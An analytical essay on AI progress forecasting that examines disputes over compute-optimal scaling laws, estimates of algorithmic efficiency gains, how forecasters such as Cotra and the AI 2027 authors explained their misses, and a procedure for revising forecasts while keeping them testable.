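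Tuning the optimiser meant choosing the batch size, the learning rate and a smoothing setting separately for each model size. Kaplan's batch of about 524,000 tokens had given small models only a few hundred updates.

Matching the learning-rate decay to each run, which Hoffmann and colleagues had proposed as the explanation, changed the exponent by only 0.03. The final set-up reached an exponent of 0.50 on RefinedWeb with a constant learning rate, so Hoffmann's law can appear without this matching. Decay improves the models, more so at larger budgets, but has little effect on which model size is best.

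The effect of each correction might depend on which ones came before it. One further experiment allows a partial check, because Porian and colleagues also combined the tuned optimiser with the old cost count and the old warm-up. On RefinedWeb, the exponents were:

| | Old cost count and warm-up | Corrected cost count and warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Old optimiser settings | 0.835 | 0.602 |
| Tuned optimiser settings | 0.717 | 0.497 |

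Tuning lowers the exponent by 0.118 in the first column and 0.105 in the second. The effects are nearly additive, so it makes sense to give each factor a share of the error. Ord could not do this for reinforcement learning and longer outputs.

Porian and colleagues knew which exponent they hoped to reach, and researchers in that position can stop making corrections once the answer looks right. They also tuned their models at 20 tokens per parameter, the optimal ratio under Hoffmann's law. They estimate that this made little difference, and settings tuned on one collection of text gave nearly the same exponent on the other. When they trained a model with about three times the largest amount of compute in their fit, its prediction error matched their extrapolated trend. Their experiments were still much smaller than Hoffmann's.

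### The same disagreement in algebra

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, worked mainly from the formulas in the two original papers. Hoffmann and colleagues had described a model's prediction error L as

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where E is the error that no amount of training can remove. Minimising L for a fixed C gives a best size that grows as C^(β/(α+β)). With α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which are Epoch AI's re-estimates, the exponent is 0.51.

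Pearce and Song then calculated what Kaplan and colleagues would have found if this formula were correct. Kaplan's parameter count N left out the embeddings, the tables that store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Pearce and Song estimated the full count as

N_total = N + 47,491 · N^(1/3)

In a model with about 10 million non-embedding parameters (N), embeddings make up half of all parameters. In much smaller models they make up nearly all of them, so the total grows only with the cube root of N. A law that uses N alone is therefore not a single power of C. Its exponent is about 0.76 for the smallest models, rises briefly, and then falls towards 0.51 for large ones. Pearce and Song simulated 20 models over Kaplan's range of sizes and, like Kaplan, fitted a single exponent. They got 0.78, or 0.74 with Hoffmann's original constants.

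They also trained five models with fewer than 5 million parameters each. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embedding parameters. Replacing Kaplan's decay schedule with Hoffmann's raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, but it should have fallen if Hoffmann's explanation were right.

The miscount is the largest cause in both analyses, but its estimated size differs. In Pearce and Song's simulation, it explains slightly more than the whole difference between 0.51 and 0.73. In Porian's experiments, it explains only 0.13 of a total change of 0.34 on RefinedWeb. Part of the reason is probably that some of Pearce and Song's simulated models are as small as 790 parameters, and the miscount matters most at that scale.

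A calculation can show that a factor is large enough to explain a gap, but other factors may also have contributed. Pearce and Song calculated that one factor was enough to produce the old exponent, which could easily have persuaded readers that there was nothing else to find. Porian and colleagues changed the settings and found other factors, including the warm-up problem, which the calculation did not reveal.

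### Algorithmic progress as a remainder

Forecasters also need to know how much better training methods have become over several years. They usually express this through "effective computation", the amount that older methods would have needed to reach the same results:

growth in effective computation = growth in physical computation × growth in efficiency

Suppose this year's best model performs as well as last year's methods would have with 15 times last year's computation. If developers used 5 times last year's computation, the remaining factor is 15 / 5 = 3, which forecasters call algorithmic progress.

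Economists have long used the same subtraction. In 1957 Robert Solow calculated how much of the growth in American output came from extra capital and labour, and attributed the rest, now called the Solow residual, to technical change. A year earlier, Moses Abramovitz had called a similar remainder a "measure of our ignorance".

A residual can fit any gap because it is calculated from the result. The efficiency gain would be 6 if the best model had matched 30 times the computation, and 2 if it had matched 10 times. Saying that "algorithms improved faster than expected" therefore only restates the gap, unless someone has measured the algorithms separately.

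Errors in the other two quantities also end up in the residual. If a developer used 10 times as much computation but outsiders estimated 5 times, the true efficiency gain in the example is 1.5-fold rather than 3-fold. Leaked benchmark questions would raise the residual too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Anson Ho, gives an extreme case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain in a month, or 5^12 ≈ 240 million times a year.

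Calling all the progress that computation doesn't explain "algorithmic" suggests a cause that nobody has established. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a post introducing an argument by Beren Millidge, objects to the name because much of this progress may come from better training data.

### Adding up the known innovations

Ho and others estimated in 2024 that the efficiency of pre-training had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this total by combining the gains from individual innovations. They trained small models with and without particular innovations from that period, such as newer ways of encoding word order and adjusting the learning rate.

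Together, all the innovations Gundlach and colleagues tested cut computation by a factor of 7.9 at small scale. Multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7, so the innovations partly overlapped. For three changes they didn't test, they took estimates from other research: a factor of 2 for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The combined factor was about 76, which is 290 times too small.

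They then tested whether some gains grow with scale. The most important comparison was between the LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time, and the Transformer, which replaced it after 2017. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer, and fitted this formula to each:

L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern Transformer, so the Transformer's error falls faster as computation grows. Setting the two errors equal shows that, to match a Transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM needs more computation by a factor that grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. By this formula, the factor is about 6 at 10^15 operations and about 37 at 10^17.

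An older version of the Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's. The smaller innovations between the two versions therefore mostly reduced computation by a similar proportion at every scale.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for 2023 training budgets:

| Change | Estimated saving by 2023 |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer, with model sizes following Kaplan's law | 352 times |
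| From Kaplan's law to Hoffmann's | 3.7 times |
| Innovations with the same effect at every scale | 2.6 times |
| Total, before rounding | 3,360 times |

On a log scale, the two changes whose effects grow with computation make up 88% of the total. One is the correction of Kaplan's law. When developers stopped following its mistaken recommendation, the change counted as an improvement in algorithms, and the estimated size of that improvement grew as they trained larger models.

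A residual can therefore include algorithmic progress relative to an LSTM even when a developer has invented nothing for a year and has only used more computation. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models would improve by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM. Compared with an ordinary Transformer at the same scale, they would have a constant twofold advantage, so their measured progress would be zero.

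### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The main weakness of Gundlach's estimate is that it extrapolates far beyond the data. Ho points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Over that distance, small errors in the exponents become large errors in the estimate. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured results at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. That range includes the 22,000 they set out to explain, so the remaining factor of 6.5 between the two estimates may not need a further cause.

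The central figure has also fallen by about half, from 6,930 in the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at a 2026 conference to 3,360 in the current text. The share from scale-dependent changes has been more stable, at close to 90% in both versions.

Porian found that poor settings for small models had made Kaplan's law too steep, which is a reason to worry about the exponents in particular. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each type of network and checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version they used. But few researchers have studied how to scale up LSTMs, and better settings might reduce the difference.

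Other evidence suggests that Gundlach and colleagues may have underestimated the role of scale. They treated mixture of experts as a constant twofold saving, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the saving grew with the amount of computation. One estimated a sevenfold saving at 10^22 operations, and the other a twentyfold saving at 10^20.

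The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training, so they can't show whether the faster progress since 2024 follows the same pattern. Ho notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training computation, which scale-dependent gains can't easily explain.

### Old data with new models, and the reverse

Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the training data, so their experiments can't test Millidge's argument. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) varied the data by combining old and new data with old and new training recipes. They chose one published recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb.

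They trained models from these combinations with up to 10^19 operations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At the largest budget, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

Patel and Han describe the effects of data and the recipe as mostly independent, because adding the two effects explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the gains overlap when measured in computation. Multiplying the separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44, while Patel and Han's combined estimate of 1.57 times a year comes to only about 15 over six years. A forecaster who multiplied the separate gains would overstate the total threefold.

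The value of training data also depends on the test. Training on The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, program code and patents, gave worse results than training on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because such material helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. The Pile might have done better on a programming benchmark.

Their split between data and algorithms at 10^19 operations may not hold for frontier models either. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit most from careful filtering because they have little capacity to spare, and Forethought cites research in which the benefit of filtering disappears with enough computation. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, by contrast, grows with scale.

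### Three, six or sixteen times a year

Estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency differ widely. Ho's survey includes his 2024 paper with colleagues, a 2025 analysis by Scher, another by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and the Rosetta Stone paper behind the ECI. The experiments by Gundlach and by Patel and Han give lower figures:

| Estimate | Gain per year | Reported range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
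| Patel and Han | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 | Experiments with up to 10^19 operations |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Not given as a yearly range | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 budgets |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | Past models, pre-training only |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 | 2 to 40 | Past models, mostly pre-training |
| Rosetta Stone paper, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 | Past models, mostly pre-training |
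| Scher | 16 | 2 to 200 around a best guess of 20 | Past models, mostly pre-training |

The ranges don't all mean the same thing. Patel and Han's range covers one standard deviation and leaves out the uncertainty from their choice of recipes and settings, which is why it looks so precise. Scher's is an 80% interval around his overall judgement.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each estimate counts. The 2024 paper covers only pre-training, by design. The Rosetta Stone paper and Scher's analysis include some gains from later training, but public data on the computation used there are scarce. If a model's score benefits from later training and the estimate leaves out that computation, the efficiency gain looks too large.

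Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, creates a similar problem. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training computation. Counting only the smaller model's training gives a more than 30-fold reduction in computation, but the developer had to train the larger model first. Some of the studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found fast progress.

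Estimates also depend on the statistical method. Scher compared models that reached similar scores at different dates to measure how quickly the computation needed for a given score fell. This requires few assumptions, but only a handful of models may be available at each score. The 2024 paper fitted one equation to many models, which uses more data but assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill argues that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

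Agreement between estimates can be misleading too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post on LessWrong, discusses three estimates that imply the required computation halves every 6 to 8 months. The post argues that two concern training efficiency and the third concerns the efficiency of running a finished model, so they don't confirm one another.

Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year once later training is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He has doubts because, at that rate, efficiency would have improved a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and he finds it hard to see how the known differences between their algorithms could explain so much. Better data and gains that grow with scale could explain part of it, though he isn't sure they explain enough.

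A forecaster can reasonably conclude that training efficiency has improved severalfold a year, but not that faster-than-expected efficiency gains caused a particular forecast to miss. The estimates of 3 and 16 differ by a factor of 5.3, more than the fivefold growth in physical computation in the earlier example. A forecaster who used 3 and saw faster progress than expected could switch to 16, cite a published source, and close the gap without learning what caused it. To avoid this, the forecaster needs to choose the estimate beforehand and use the same definition of computation when checking the result.

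Because these gains depend on scale, a forecast also shouldn't vary computation and efficiency independently. Using an earlier version of Gundlach's figures, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as computation grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months at a constant 10^18 operations. The slower rate multiplies efficiency by 1.9 each year.

Suppose efficiency triples each year, with a factor of 1.9 that would occur without more computation and a factor of 1.6 that comes from using five times as much. If growth in computation then slows from fivefold to twofold, a forecaster who keeps the efficiency gain at 3 will predict sixfold growth in effective computation. Reducing the scale-dependent factor in proportion on a log scale gives about 4.6. A forecaster who didn't make this adjustment would find progress slower than expected and might look for a new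 obstacle, although only the growth in computation, which was already in the model, had changed.

Larger experiments would narrow these estimates. A developer could train a model with current amounts of computation but with data and methods from several years ago, then compare it with a current model. The yearly estimates from past models can't replace that comparison, because developers rarely use old methods at a new scale. A full-scale run would be expensive and produce a model nobody needed, but a few runs at intermediate scales would show whether the Transformer's advantage keeps growing and whether the benefit of filtered data fades.

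## How forecasters have explained their misses

A forecaster who chooses an estimate of algorithmic progress after seeing the result can explain away almost any gap between the forecast and the result. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how political experts explain their failed forecasts. Several AI forecasters have since published detailed accounts of their own errors, so we can check whether their explanations were better than the political experts'.

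### The defences Tetlock collected

Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on a project that ran for almost 20 years. According to Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, Tetlock gave each expert three possible outcomes of a political or economic question, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert rated each outcome's likelihood from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10, so Tetlock could treat them as probabilities and compare them with what happened. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock describes political experts as good at posing questions and imagining possible futures but "not very good at forecasting".

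When their forecasts failed, some of the experts said they had been almost right. Others said that only the timing was off, or that an outside shock had intervened. Still others said they had made the right mistake, because it was better to err on the side of caution.

Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, reports two findings that make these defences look suspicious. Experts often asked for credit for their own near misses, but almost none gave it to rivals whose predicted events had nearly happened. When Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for near misses and right mistakes, the experts he called hedgehogs, who interpret most events through one big idea, still did worse than the rest. Forecasters who began the project confident in their own ability sounded sceptical of forecasting in general by the end.

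These explanations are sometimes true. In Quebec's 1995 referendum, 49.4% voted for independence, so anyone who had forecast secession was almost right. "Only the timing was off" is a precise claim if the forecaster says how far off it was and which later date would count as a failure. An outside shock is a reasonable explanation if other people can document it and the forecaster would also have acknowledged a shock that helped the forecast. "It was the right mistake" may be good advice about which error does less harm, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

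Experts also defend their misses by saying that an unlikely outcome happened. This defence is weaker the lower the probability they gave that outcome. Tetlock says that the best political experts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning in 2016, while the most overconfident gave her 95% to 98%. Her defeat favours the first group's view by a factor of 6 to 15, because that group gave it a probability of about 30% and the second group gave it only 2% to 5%.

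### Benchmark forecasts that were too slow

In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict AI benchmark scores. For MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected about 13% by June 2022, but the best model reached 50%. In a review a year later, Steinhardt noted that progress had also beaten the forecast on a broad test of knowledge but had fallen short on a test of robustness. These results show the direction of the errors but don't explain them. Google's Minerva, the model that reached 50%, had extra training on mathematical text, a specific factor that other developers could test.

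The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran a larger tournament in 2022 and later scored the answers. On four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other questions) had given the observed results an average probability of about 10%, and the AI experts about 25%. The institute's later panels made the same kind of error, so knowing that earlier forecasts had been too slow evidently wasn't enough to correct the next ones. The panels forecast a score of 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, and the observed score was 33%.

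A survey of 421 people did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* (2026) compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
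| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Epoch AI read the few dozen written rationales for the Cybench forecasts and suggested that the forecasts were low because some people had not extended the existing trend and some thought developers would avoid publishing high scores that suggested dangerous abilities. Forecasters could correct both errors next time. They wrote these rationales before the result, so they did not invent them to excuse the miss, but only a small minority explained their forecasts.

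The revenue miss got the most careful treatment. Epoch AI concluded that the main reason for it was that revenue grew about 4.8 times in one year. Few forecasters seem to have confused annualised revenue (the latest month multiplied by 12) with revenue for the whole year. Of 33 written rationales, nine clearly used annualised revenue and only two clearly used the full year. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date, because it relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. But even tripling the end-of-year figure of about $6.4 billion, as the more optimistic rationales would have done, gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low.

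The old starting figure may matter more than that conclusion suggests. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure people saw. If they had applied the same multiple to $6.4 billion, they would have forecast $21.8 billion, which closes about half of the gap on a log scale. This explanation can be checked against company revenue, but it leaves the rest of the gap unexplained.

Epoch AI was puzzled that the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. It doubted that faulty questions had capped the scores, because other analyses put the error rate at 5–10% and the many models it had tested had, between them, solved 87% of the problems. It suggested that the cause might be remaining weaknesses in the models or chance, and didn't think forecasters should change their views much. OpenAI's audit then found faulty tests in at least 16% of the benchmark. Faulty questions are therefore a more plausible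 explanation than they seemed in January, but they did not set a firm ceiling near 81%, since the models had solved 87% of the problems between them.

Another explanation failed almost immediately. In late 2025 many commentators thought AI agents would remain unreliable until developers solved some basic problem, such as "continual learning" (the ability to keep learning from experience after training). In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls preparing a video on why people expected slower progress and finding that opinion had reversed before he published it. Programmers had discovered that Claude Opus 4.5 could do substantial projects alone, though as far as he could tell nobody had made progress on the supposed obstacles.

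This explanation was bold in Popper's sense, since it ruled out useful agents until someone removed the obstacle. In its place, Wiblin proposes that more data, more computation and reinforcement learning made errors rarer at each step of a long job. A model with a 1% chance of failing at each step finishes 37% of 100-step jobs. Halving the failure rate raises that to 61%, which may be enough to make delegation worthwhile. Agents can therefore become useful suddenly without a jump in the underlying trend. Wiblin notes that GPT-5 was exactly on that trend, even though it had disappointed the public.

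### Cotra's 24 hours

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast was a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. Reaching that from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes would require a doubling about every 185 days, which is close to the long-run rate. Her 80th percentile, 40 hours, implied a doubling every 138 days. On METR's old task suite, the horizon had doubled every 109 days since 2024, and continuing at that rate would have taken it past 60 hours by then. METR published that figure two weeks after her forecast, but forecasters had been discussing a faster recent trend since March 2025. Cotra mentioned the faster trend herself but gave it little weight.

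A month later she explained in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) why the forecast already looked much too low. Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, and at the recent pace it no longer seemed plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by then, which implies a doubling every 107 days from Opus 4.6 onward.

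The 12-hour measurement couldn't justify that change by itself, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and the lower end matched Opus 4.5's central estimate. But Cotra had other evidence. METR's suite contained 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler from very precise instructions, work that would take a person weeks or months. This evidence supported her explanation, which identified a wrong growth rate rather than a new cause.

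She did propose a new reason why growth could become even faster in future. A one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to split among several people, but a month-long project often consists of smaller pieces that a team can do in parallel. If agents can reliably complete 80-hour pieces, some could manage the project while others do the pieces, and together they might complete projects of almost any length. The measured time horizon would then grow faster than exponentially.

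Planned Obsolescence describes a way to test this, which Cotra credits to a colleague: measure how long a task takes a large team, instead of one person as METR does. The two times are similar for the tasks in METR's suite, because almost all of them take under 20 hours. They should diverge for longer tasks, and if the explanation is right, horizons measured in team time should follow a steadier trend. Cotra doubts the extreme version, because splitting up a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

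Cotra's revised forecast did better in the short run than her January one. At the rate implied by her January median, the time horizon would have been about 10 hours in early May, when METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Nobody can score her 100-hour guess on the original suite, as she predicted. Her estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year hardly changed. She gave 10% in January, and although other forecasters had persuaded her that this was a bit high, she returned to it because of Opus 4.6.

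Cotra had already been too cautious in her 2020 bio-anchors forecast, which combined estimates of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. In a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander finds that she was close on spending and hardware. But she had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and Alexander puts the true figure at 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of 3.7-fold and 243-fold.

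Alexander also traces the error to Cotra's main source, a study of how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. Later research found much faster gains on harder tasks, where researchers had not yet used up the easy improvements. This is a good explanation because the later research doesn't depend on her miss. The 200% figure is less secure, since published estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency range from about 1.6-fold to 16-fold and some are residuals. Correcting that input would not have helped in January 2026, when she used a trend line with no input for algorithms.

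### AI 2027 and the dispute over its model

*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published this scenario in April 2025. It describes AI progress month by month, with an AI that outperforms human programmers in early 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says its timeline was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland expected slower progress. The group's model gave December 2028 for a "superhuman coder", and his own median was 2030.

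The most detailed criticism of that model came from a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected above all to its "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, all the later ones together take a finite time:

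T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

If the first doubling takes five months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whether it starts at one second or one hour. The forecast date therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve and surprisingly little on the present ability of AI systems.

titotal also objected that the group had not shown that its curves fitted past data. Other readers shared the main worry. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalls that its author had set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code.

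Lifland corrected some of the problems in an updated model in June 2025, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied. Lifland agreed that the model was imperfect but defended publishing it because readers could then see and criticise the reasoning behind the scenario, and because he considered it the least bad model available. titotal replied that a model needs a strong theoretical justification or a good record against existing data before anyone bases decisions on it. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* calls this the main disagreement, and argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

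Later evidence has not settled whether growth is superexponential, because METR's data fit several curves about equally well and its tasks became too short in 2026. But titotal was right that the curve's shape mattered too much. In August 2026 the group itself called it a "huge" weakness that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend is and so get vastly different forecasts.

### How the authors graded themselves

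In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. A pace of 100% means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 50% means that events take twice as long to arrive. To convert a pace into a date, the authors count from April 2025, or 2025.25 as a decimal year:

actual date = 2025.25 + (scenario date − 2025.25) / pace

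For example, in the scenario the leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Computing power grew mostly at the predicted rate.

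METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model, among runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. The graph that the forecasters shared in April 2025 contained an error, and the horizon was growing at only 66% of the graph's pace. Using the model's own output is reasonable for judging the model, but the public saw the graph, so 66% is the right figure for judging the published forecast.

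Combining the measures required another choice. Seven of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within categories and then across them. They argue that most of the uncertainty is about what a given amount of computation can achieve, not about how much there will be. That reason doesn't depend on the result, but the choice makes a large difference:

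| Grading method | Pace | Implied arrival of an AI that automates coding |
|---|---|---|
| February, averaged by category | 58–66% | November 2027 to April 2028 |
| February, averaged over individual predictions | 75–84% | May to August 2027 |
| August, several methods | 70–90% | March to October 2027 |

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the grade to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75% as his working figure. Some of the rise probably reflects faster progress in 2026. But the update also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor result on SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Dropping old questions makes sense when measuring the current pace, but it means the August grade is not a revision of the February one.

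The lowest grade, 17%, was for uplift in AI software research. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, an *AI 2027* author attributes it mostly to a revised estimate of the starting value. After the group published the scenario, METR reported a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down, and the group then lowered its estimate for early 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, the group's estimate for late 2025 is about the same as its original estimate for the start of that year.

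This explanation names a factor, and the randomised trial supports it independently of the grade. However, nobody directly observed uplift across AI research in either period. The authors compared two of their own estimates, so the 17% reflects their change of opinion at least as much as what actually happened.

### What they changed in the model

During 2025 the authors lengthened their forecasts, and by year's end Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029. They define this as an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. The correction soon looked too large. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that coding agents had improved faster than expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo's median moved to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

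Two of the changes accounted for much of the shift in the forecasts. Both men had assumed that the time horizon doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut this doubling time to 4 months and Lifland cut it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

A simplified calculation shows the rough size of each change. From an 80% horizon of one hour, a working year of about 2,000 hours is 11 doublings away, and three years is 12.6. At 5.5 months per doubling, reaching the three-year target takes 69 months. The faster doubling time reduces that to 50 months, and then lowering the target to one year reduces it to 44. In the group's actual model, successive doublings get shorter, so its dates moved less than this.

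The faster doubling time had support in the data. The AI Futures Project cites METR's new task suite, the latest models' results on it, and further analysis of its own. The new suite is the weakest of these reasons because it made progress across the same models look faster. Results from Opus 4.6 and other new models are better evidence.

Kokotajlo's lower target is harder to defend. He said he lowered it because Opus 4.6 was impressive, but nobody can observe the horizon that an automated coder needs until one exists. The rapid adoption of coding agents gives him some support. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early February, which suggests that agents with horizons of hours were already more useful than he had assumed. That is a reason to lower the target, but it doesn't establish whether the new value should be six months, one year or two years.

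By August the authors had accepted this criticism in substance. Lifland and colleagues say it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways of setting the date, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift, and gave uplift the most weight. In its simplest form, the uplift method is

uplift after t months = 1 + (u − 1) · 2^(t/d)

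where u is the present uplift and d is the doubling time of uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's medians are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The answer depends heavily on numbers that people measure badly:

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Months until uplift reaches 20 |
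|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (top of the range Kokotajlo takes from METR's trials) | 5 months | 33 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | 21 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | 5 months | 13 |

The evidence for the doubling time comes from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 within seven months. But the first figure is the median among 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey about a different model. The uplift target of 20 is still closer to what people experience than a time horizon of one year.

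All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people guessed the parameters for all three methods and already had views about the answer. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters.

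They also clarified in August that their dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically possible. They had previously been unclear about whether the forecasts allowed for government intervention, and some of them had assumed the forecasts did not. A delay caused by regulation will therefore no longer count against the forecasts. They stated this assumption in advance, unlike Tetlock's experts, who used the "outside shock" defence afterwards, but readers will still need to separate technical delays from political ones.

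The scenario's predictions for the end of 2026 offer an earlier test of the revised forecasts than the date of an automated coder. The scenario predicts that the leading company will be earning $55 billion a year, and Wiblin reports that Anthropic had already reached an annualised $47 billion in May. It also predicts that AI will be speeding up software research by a factor of 1.9. This measure received the lowest grade in February, but if METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled and that AI is the main reason, it has nearly caught up with the original scenario, and the authors' downward correction was too large there as well.

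## Revising a forecast so that it can still fail

When the AI Futures Project graded its own forecast, *AI 2027*, a reader asked on its blog what release dates and 80% time horizons it had originally predicted for the scenario's first two AI systems. The website seemed to place the releases in late 2025 and late 2026, but a graph circulating online suggested other dates, and one of its four curves was marked as erroneous. The project had been unusually open about its revisions, but the reader still couldn't tell which numbers to check.

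### The procedure

A forecaster can revise a forecast without losing the means to test it by following five steps.

1. Date the forecast and freeze it, together with its code and data. This stops the forecaster from moving it towards the result, whether on purpose or through faulty memory.

2. State beforehand which results would count against it. The statement should name the measure, the date and the rule for scoring cheating, and specify what happens if the measure stops working, as METR's did above 16 hours. Without it, the forecaster can always reply that the forecast was almost right or that only the timing was off.

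3. After a miss, keep the old version and go on scoring it. The miss may have been noise or a single jump. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, returned to Anthropic's old trend after Claude Mythos Preview had risen above it. Anyone who had thrown the old forecast away would have missed its recovery.

4. Publish the new version beside the old one, name the factor that changed, and include at least one prediction that the old version doesn't make. For reinforcement learning, this might be how far scores on computer-graded tasks will pull ahead of the rest. This prevents a revision that does nothing except fit the miss.

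5. Score both versions on later data only. The forecaster adjusted the new version to fit the miss, so that result can't also count in its favour.

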